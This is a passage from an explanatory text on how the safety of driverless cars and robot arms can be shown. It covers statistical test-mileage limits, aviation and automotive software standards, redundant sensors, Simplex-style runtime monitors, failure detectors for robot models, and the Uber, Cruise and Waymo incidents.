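| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A bank could test its cheque reader in an afternoon, but testing an aircraft or a self-driving car can take far longer. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly 3 billion hours, and 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

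The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies during the test, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes longer still. The random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, so to know the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars that are truly 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of clearly showing it, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

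The software engineer Derek Jones called the estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because a company could use more than 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list, Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins. Jones's fleet would already be in mass use, so its passengers and other road users would face the risk before anyone knew how large it was.

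### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test

Engineers had run into the same problem with ordinary code decades earlier. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure.

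They also examined a possible shortcut, which was to fix each fault as it appeared, plot how fast the failure rate fell and extend the line. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need to get below about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. (The match with the earlier 340,000 years is a coincidence.)

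Littlewood and Strigini found that the gains from testing shrink because the most frequent faults show up first, just as common road hazards show up before rare ones. For a military-style command and control program, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

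Repairing ordinary code can introduce a new fault, just as retraining a network can. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

They also gave a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is 50%. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give such a person even odds of a thousand more, but very little reason to expect a billion.

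### How much prior evidence helps

Developers have some evidence about a car's safety before they road-test it, since they have designed it, simulated it and tested its parts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much such evidence could reduce the test mileage needed. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road test, that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that they can check by conventional means.

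The team then made the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief. The car is either exactly 100 times safer or, with a probability of 10%, very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds in its favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of

e^((1.09 − 0.0109) × *n* / 100,000,000)

and they reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the car has to drive 476 million miles.

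Prior evidence can cut 206 million of the 275 million miles from the road test, but only if the engineers can justify being 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Justifying this confidence may be as hard as the road test. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same problem for failure limits like those set for aircraft. To expect a million hours without failure after a thousand hours of testing, someone has to more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts.

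All these totals assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the engineers release new software after 69 million miles without a death. If they are 99% sure it is no worse than the old version, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the engineers no longer have separate strong evidence about the car they are testing. The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city. The Waymo update that led cars to drive past school buses shows that this much doubt can be realistic.

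Strigini agrees that assuming no change is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful, because if a company's mileage would be too small for a car that never changed, it is certainly too small for one that does.

### Standards written for code

Aircraft makers couldn't test for 3 billion hours either, yet passenger jets have flown with software in their flight controls since the 1980s. Regulators accepted that software because of how engineers had written and checked it. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and its predecessor DO-178B both take this approach. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods that predict failure rates from development data because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

 

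Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, were more critical. In their paraphrase, DO-178B required a very low probability of failure, stated that nobody could prove it, and then allowed another, insufficient method instead. They pointed out that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable program, and that the industry had collected little evidence of how well its practices worked. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard from which the car industry derived its own, also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

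The approved method still gave programmers a route to certification. They write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They then test the code against the requirements and check that the tests have exercised all of it. For the most critical aircraft software, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. SMIRK's braking rule has a line of this kind:

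```
if time_left < 4 and is_pedestrian(image):
```

Three tests are enough for this line. In one, both conditions are true and the car brakes. In the other two, a different condition is false each time and the car doesn't brake. But these tests show almost nothing about which images make `is_pedestrian` true. A reviewer also can't trace any of the network's 7.5 million weights to a requirement, because no one wrote requirements for individual weights.

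As early as 2016, Matthieu Roy, a French specialist in dependable software, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that nobody would put a machine-learning algorithm into a plane, because nobody could prove the system correct.

The car standard, ISO 26262, also favoured systems supervised by a driver. It grades each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how severe the harm could be and how easily the driver could control the situation. The grades run from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. A fault that an attentive driver can easily correct may get a low grade or none, but the same fault can need a much higher grade if there is no driver.

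Borg and colleagues examined the mismatch in six workshops with Swedish car and truck engineers, including some from Volvo. The participants could not settle several basic questions about how to apply ISO 26262:

- Is a trained network a single unit of software or a larger component?
- The standard requires complete test coverage, but what would that mean for a network?
- Which measure of accuracy should the requirements specify, and how high should it be?
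- Could engineers treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure?

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but expects engineers to prevent software faults through careful work. A neural network's mistakes resemble both. The same image produces the same wrong answer every time, as with a software fault, but nobody knows when such an image will next appear on the road, just as nobody knows when a hardware part will fail.

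The researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, mostly from the car and aerospace industries. Twenty-nine said their organisation found it particularly difficult to check features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to do so. The respondents volunteered, so the figures may not be representative. The respondents' preferred remedy was simulated testing. Workshop participants also favoured an independent monitor that would switch to ordinary software when a network received unfamiliar inputs.

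Borg and colleagues concluded that the car industry needed new standards, because small amendments to ISO 26262 would not be enough. (Standards bodies have since published several.) They also recommended learning from aerospace, where researchers had studied neural networks for flight control in the early 2000s. That work had shown that engineers need to keep records of training data and network designs as carefully as they do for code.

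The mismatch kept trained networks out of the most critical roles, but it was not evidence that they failed more often than conventional code. Neither had been shown to fail as rarely as once in a billion hours, though only conventional code had an accepted substitute for that demonstration.

### Safer than whom?

Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with the average American driver. The argument for this benchmark is strong because replacing average drivers with a slightly safer machine would save lives. But the benchmark is hard to set precisely. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Police records may miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so a company that reports every scrape can look worse than human drivers even if its cars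 are at least as safe.

Others would compare the machine with a careful driver. The standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The average driver's record includes drunk driving, and few passengers would accept a taxi driver who was only that safe. If the 41% of fatal crashes that involve alcohol accounted for 41% of deaths and very few of the miles, the rate for the remaining drivers would be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car met that rate would take about 466 million miles without a death. Sober drivers aren't always careful, though, and nobody keeps national crash statistics for those who are.

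American vehicle safety law uses a third standard, protection against "unreasonable risk", which doesn't compare the car with a human driver. A regulator can therefore act on one dangerous behaviour even if the car is safer than people overall. Waymo recalled its cars for passing school buses, though it knew of no collisions. But the standard contains no number, so developers can't calculate in advance how much testing would satisfy it.

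RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a crash by a car that wasn't quite ready could cause a backlash strong enough to stop the industry. Waiting could also lead to deaths that the cars would have prevented. Strigini notes that another RAND report favoured early adoption so that the cars would improve sooner, and that this raises an ethical question about moving risk from future road users to present ones. Littlewood and Strigini had suggested that society could openly set a less strict limit for some systems when they first enter service. They regarded that as a political decision about acceptable risk, and preferred it to claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.

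## How can a robot be more reliable than the network inside it?

A network that misses one obstacle in 10,000 falls far short of the failure limits for cars and aircraft. Engineers can still build a more reliable machine around it by adding parts that catch or limit its mistakes, an approach called fault-tolerant design. They used this approach long before deep learning, for example by putting duplicate flight computers in airliners. How much an extra part helps depends mostly on whether it fails at the same time as the network.

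### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose that a car has two separate detection channels, one using a camera and the other using lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The car brakes if either channel reports an obstacle, and each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

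Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, such as heavy spray from a lorry. The rate of joint misses is then about

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5/1,000,000

which is 500 times worse. The second channel still makes the car 20 times better than one channel alone. But further work on the other 95% of misses would achieve almost nothing, because the shared causes now account for nearly all the joint misses.

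Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. The required number of encounters without a miss is three divided by the failure rate, so showing that one channel misses no more than one obstacle in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters. Showing directly that the pair misses no more than one in 100 million takes 300 million. The driver-assistance company Mobileye has used this argument for developing a camera system and a radar-and-lidar system separately. This reduction is valid only if the engineers can justify assuming independence, and tests of each channel alone provide no evidence for it.

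In ordinary software, programs written separately may not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without consulting one another. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people had found the same parts of the problem hard.

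Trained networks can share weaknesses in the same way. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues warn in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021) that a backup model may have the same defects as the main one, or more. Two detectors trained on the same photographs could both miss a person in an unusual costume. To reduce this risk, developers can use different training data or different kinds of sensor, or replace one network with a method that doesn't use learning.

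### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Carmakers disagree about how much sensor redundancy a driverless car needs. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras are cheap and can in principle supply enough information, since people drive by sight. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict.

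When two channels disagree about an obstacle, engineers have to choose between more false braking and more missed obstacles. If each channel reports an obstacle that isn't there once in 1,000 miles, a car that brakes when either one reports an obstacle will brake for nothing about twice in 1,000 miles. If the car brakes only when both agree, false braking nearly disappears, but the car misses every obstacle that either channel misses. The extra sensor need not make detection worse, since software could ignore it.

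Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on a surgical robot in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. A monitor using a camera on the robot's wrist caught 95.6% of failures, and one using a fixed camera caught 46.2%. Sounding an alarm when either monitor detected a failure raised detection only to 96.2%, and requiring both lowered it to 45.6%. If the monitors' misses had been independent, 2.4% of failures would have escaped both. The actual figure was 3.8%, or about 12 of 320 failures instead of 8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

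The evidence for cars is less direct. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those conditions would affect radar much less than cameras. But nobody has run the same driving software with and without the extra sensors on the same roads, and Tesla's and Waymo's cars differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their records to show whether the extra sensors help.

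A car with several sensors may still have only one independent channel. If one network receives all the sensor data and produces one list of objects, a mistake in that network affects everything that relies on the list. The extra sensors protect the car if a camera is blinded, but not if the software misinterprets good data.

### A simple controller that can take over

A backup doesn't have to be as capable as the network it protects. The computer scientist Lui Sha used this idea in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can prove safe with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. It works in a loop:

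1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. A runtime monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the action.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

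15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake once the obstacle is less than 20.25 metres away. At 20 metres the car could still stop, but by the next check it could not. As long as the monitor and brakes work, the network can propose anything at all without causing this collision. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about its weights, and they have built proved safety nets for aircraft on the same principle.

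The monitor does have to know that the obstacle is there. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that solves this with lidar and geometry instead of a trained network. Its detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle if

height ≥ *k* × distance + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings of the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the detector would find anything at least half a metre tall within 40 metres. The engineers can then work out the highest speed at which the car can stop within that distance.

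Perception Simplex brakes too often. Its detector finds obstacles but cannot determine whether they are in the car's lane, and the system's only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues added two-way communication between the monitor and the learned system. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the reason to the learned planner, which can propose something safer before the monitor brakes. The monitor also receives the lane markings found by the learned system. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

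Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted monitor from using the output of an untrusted network. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is acceptable if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. The car is then as safe as with the older design, Perception Simplex, when only the obstacle detector fails, but less safe when both detectors fail. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous action directly and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous action if the monitor doesn't intervene. When both errors occur, the chance of a dangerous action is 75% with no monitor, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the new design.

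The team tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, using an end-to-end driving model that they forced to ignore a parked obstacle. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (monitor receives lane markings) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

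The driving model couldn't accept corrections from the monitor, so the team tested the corrections with a different planner in another simulator. That planner got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, usually by changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

These are encouraging results for a narrow problem. The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane markings, and the team did not test both halves of the design in one car. In the CARLA test, the lane markings and the obstacle list came from the same end-to-end model. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the condition in the proof, but something that disrupts the whole model could corrupt both at once.

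### Rules that limit motion

A checker can also apply fixed limits to a network's output. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software capped its speed and steering angle whatever the learned controller requested. A fixed cap can't take account of traffic, however. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed a set of rules that can, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

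gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* is the speed of the front car. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the rear car keeps accelerating at *a* for its whole response time *ρ* and then brakes at a gentler rate *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

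Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres a second, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. Someone therefore still has to choose the numbers in the formula, which determine how cautious the car is. If the car leaves 40 metres in a busy city, other drivers will pull into the space.

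The rules have similar formulas for sideways movement, and they require caution where a pedestrian could be hidden. If all road users obeyed them and the assumptions about braking held, they wouldn't collide with each other. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry, it stops faster than it could by braking, so the car behind could still crash into it. Like the planner in a modular pipeline, the rules can't account for a car that perception has missed.

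Waymo checks its learned planner's paths with an on-board layer that resembles Simplex, but because that layer is itself partly AI, it lacks the kind of proof that a simple controller can have. Its value depends on how rarely it makes a mistake at the same time as the planner, and only tests of the two together can measure that.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Robot arms are a harder problem because no short formula defines a safe way to fold a cloth. One alternative is to watch for signs that the network is in a situation it can't handle. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two such signs for vision-language-action models.

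The first is an unusual pattern of activity just before the model's output. The program records the activity on all the training images, then measures how far each new pattern is from the average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each neuron's activity normally varies. If a neuron averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and adds 3² = 9 to the squared distance. If the standard deviation were 6, the same value would add only 1. The full formula also accounts for neurons whose activity tends to rise and fall together.

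The second sign is repeated conflict between consecutive plans. The robot carries out only the first part of each chunk of actions before the model plans again, so each plan overlaps in time with the next. Two plans conflict if, for the same moment, one has the gripper moving left and the other has it moving right. A single conflict may be a sensible correction, so the program averages the conflict over time and raises an alarm only if it persists.

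An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to failure. A robot that has never seen a purple tablecloth may still pick up the cup on it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the outputs of several copies of a model trained on the same data. If the copies agree on how to move, the unfamiliarity probably doesn't matter, but if they disagree, the training data didn't determine the answer. The paper reports that this method detects failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than earlier methods. However, the copies can agree on a mistake they all learned from the same data.

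### A threshold with a guarantee

Each of these methods produces a score, and developers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Huang and colleagues used a simple version for their surgical robot. They recorded 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them.

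The reasoning needs no theory of how the scores behave. Suppose that the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions. Any of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one does is

1/20 = 5%

and only then does it set off a false alarm. More generally, with *N* successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of *α*, developers sort the peak scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

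The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the team might have recorded. A particular set may contain no high scores by chance, which makes the threshold too low. With 19 runs, there is about a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. More calibration runs would reduce this chance.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector whose scores are random numbers would satisfy it and still miss most failures. The guarantee further requires that the calibration runs and the later runs be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee may not hold in the unfamiliar conditions where developers most want a detector. For example, if a new lamp raises the scores of successful runs, the detector may sound an alarm on half of them, and the change would not be visible in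 the calculation.

### How well do failure detectors work?

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on successful and failed runs to predict, from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model, whether the current attempt would fail. The network added less than a millisecond to each step. When it was tested on tasks that were in neither its training nor its calibration data, the false-alarm rate was higher than conformal prediction was supposed to guarantee in three of five sets of tests.

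They also measured how often the detector gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, the better of two versions averaged 78%. On a real robot arm, no method they tested exceeded 64%. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

One remedy is to create some of the shift in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter to scenes and reworded instructions, ran the robot again and included those runs in both training and calibration. It scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On a real arm running the model π0, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. The improved detector may still be of little practical use, because more than half of the runs failed,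 so sounding an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold are easier to interpret. The table gives them for the two studies that used a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Seligmann and colleagues ran π0.5 and another vision-language-action model, X-VLA, on real robot arms. Huang and colleagues used a smaller network trained separately for each of four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot with artificial tissue.

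| Study | Robot task | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seligmann and colleagues | X-VLA, blocks | 52% | 0% |
| Seligmann and colleagues | π0.5, blocks | 82% | 14% |
| Seligmann and colleagues | X-VLA, drawer | 96% | 7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four surgical tasks, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four surgical tasks, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |

The differences within each study are as large as those between them. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on only 20 runs, so one unusual success could raise the threshold enough to hide many failures. For the surgical robot, camera position mattered most, probably because many failures happen at the instrument's tip. Its wrist monitor also did better on failures the team caused deliberately (98.7%) than on those that occurred naturally (87.8%), and real use would involve more natural failures.

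Suppose a surgical robot fails in one run out of 100 and its monitor performs as in the fourth row. In 10,000 runs, the monitor catches about 96 of the 100 failures and also interrupts about 248 successful runs. Undetected failures drop from one in 100 runs to about one in 2,300, which is a large improvement but still far from one in a million. Nearly three quarters of the alarms are false, and people who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore them.

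An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Huang and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, which may be soon enough for a slipping needle but not for a cut artery. The monitor also doesn't determine what the robot should do next. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a failure entirely when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the robot's internal activity looks normal and its plans agree. They advise against relying on the detector alone for safety around people.

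### Uber in 2018: a safeguard that waited

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had radar, lidar and cameras. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and finally classified her as a bicycle.

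Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict where she would go. It often treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop, but their data could reach the brakes only through one tracking program.

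The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Engineers had added the delay because the software raised too many false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and the software was designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

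Besides delaying its own software's braking, Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system while that software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who had to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened and was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

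### Cruise in 2023: a fallback that did the harm

A fallback can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over as a fallback and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is a common fallback because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that a side camera captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The software therefore chose the fallback using the same faulty perception that the fallback was supposed to protect people from.

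Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after crashes of this kind. The simple controller in a Simplex design can also act unsafely if engineers haven't identified when its action is safe. No single action is safe everywhere. Braking, for example, is usually safe, but not on a railway crossing.

### San Francisco in 2025: too many calls for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm before crossing. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

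In the case of the school bus in Austin, a person gave a wrong answer, but here the problem was the number of questions. Suppose that 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight agents are busy, so a team of 20 can cope easily. If a power cut makes every car send a question every two minutes, 30,000 questions arrive each hour, but 20 agents can answer only 2,400. Nearly every car then has to wait, even though no car or agent has made an error.

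The calculation for a single car had treated requests for help as independent, like the misses of two separate sensors, but a power cut affects the whole fleet at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This reduces the load on the agents, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution.

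## How do developers find rare failures before release?

Waymo learned from a real power cut that its remote assistance could not handle so many questions at once. Developers try to find such failures before release, but ordinary driving provides few examples. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, which is under 11 seconds in a ten-hour drive. Developers search their fleets' logs for these interactions, turn them into tests and training data, and install each new software version in stages.

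### From an odd event to a new release

In December 2025, Waymo described a development loop with three trained systems. The Driver plans the car's motion, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic scores the driving. A repair takes five steps:

1. The Critic goes through the fleet's logs and flags poor driving. Riders and local residents report other problems.
2. Labelling software sorts the flagged events, and engineers concentrate on the hardest.
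3. Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each event and retrains the Driver on it.
4. The retrained Driver goes through the events again in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
5. Waymo reviews the evidence and releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk.

Tesla's 221 triggers found only events that engineers had thought to describe, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. A learned critic can also flag manoeuvres that no rule mentions, and it can review millions of miles a week. But Waymo builds its Driver, Simulator and Critic from the same underlying model. If that model confuses a school bus's active and inactive signals, the Driver may pass the bus and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo argues that a good critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", but the Critic can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with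 the Driver. Complaints from riders, residents and the police are valuable partly because they don't depend on that model.

After a version of the driving software does well in simulation, developers usually test it in cars with a trained driver at the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers can continue the scene in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done. Careful drivers take over early, so engineers can see the most informative part of many events only in simulation. This supports Waymo's view that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless miles, although Waymo also has a commercial reason to hold that view because it has driven so many of them.

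Developers then release the software to a few cars at a time. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day, and an update makes a car run a stop sign once in 20,000 miles. If every car gets the update at once, there will be about 30 violations a day. If only 30 cars get it, there will be one about every three days, and engineers can withdraw the update after the first few. This check will probably miss a fault that appears once in 20 million miles, because 30 cars would take nine years to drive that far, while the whole fleet would take about a month.

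### From replayed logs to generated worlds

Replaying logs of real drives is unreliable once the tested car departs from what the real car did, so developers built simulators in which trained networks imitate other road users and react to the tested car. To save computing time, many of these simulators skip the images and give the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so they can't reveal that a camera would have missed a pedestrian.

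To test perception too, developers can reconstruct a recorded street in 3D and render it from the car's new position. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, for models developed with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. The images become inaccurate if the car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the view from there.

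A world model avoids this problem by generating the missing views. It is a network trained to produce what the sensors would record next, given the car's actions. The British company Wayve built *GAIA-2* (2025), which generates matching video for several cameras at once. Engineers can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion weights, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Engineers can also use GAIA-3 to show the same scene through a different vehicle's cameras, or to turn an ordinary drive into a dangerous one, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025).

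Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February. Waymo built it from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large collection of videos, by training it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulated scene by specifying the car's actions or the layout of the road and its users, or by describing what they want in writing. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

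Another example was a simulated flood in a cul-de-sac, with floating furniture. Two months later, a real Waymo car detected water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo has not said how its software behaved in the simulated flood, and the two scenes differ in speed and setting. But the case shows that a company that can simulate a hazard may still release software that handles a version of it badly. Engineers also have to choose the right version of the scene, run it and recognise a bad result.

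Rare failures also happen in ordinary scenes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme that covered only unusual scenes, such as encounters with elephants or tornadoes, would miss most of those crashes.

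### Does a simulated failure match a real one?

A simulator can fail to reproduce a real failure, or it can produce a failure that would never happen on a road. Engineers can check for the first error by recreating the conditions of real failures in the simulator and counting how many of the failures recur, and for the second by staging simulated failures on a test track and counting how many happen there.

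Suppose that 45 of 50 real failures recur in the simulator, but only 10 of 40 simulated failures happen on the track. The simulator reproduces known failures well, but three quarters of the new failures found in it may not be real. Retraining a network to avoid those could make its real driving worse. Engineers can't make either comparison for events that have never happened and are too dangerous to stage.

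Engineers can also compare simulated and real crashes in aggregate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan team simulated a test town called Mcity and filled it with simulated human drivers. Those drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's real crash data. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in nearby Ann Arbor.

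This is good evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic as a background for tests. It is weaker evidence about a driverless car's failures, because it doesn't test whether simulated rain confuses a camera the way real rain does. National police records may also miss 60% of crashes, and if Michigan's records have the same gaps, a simulator that matches them has too few minor crashes.

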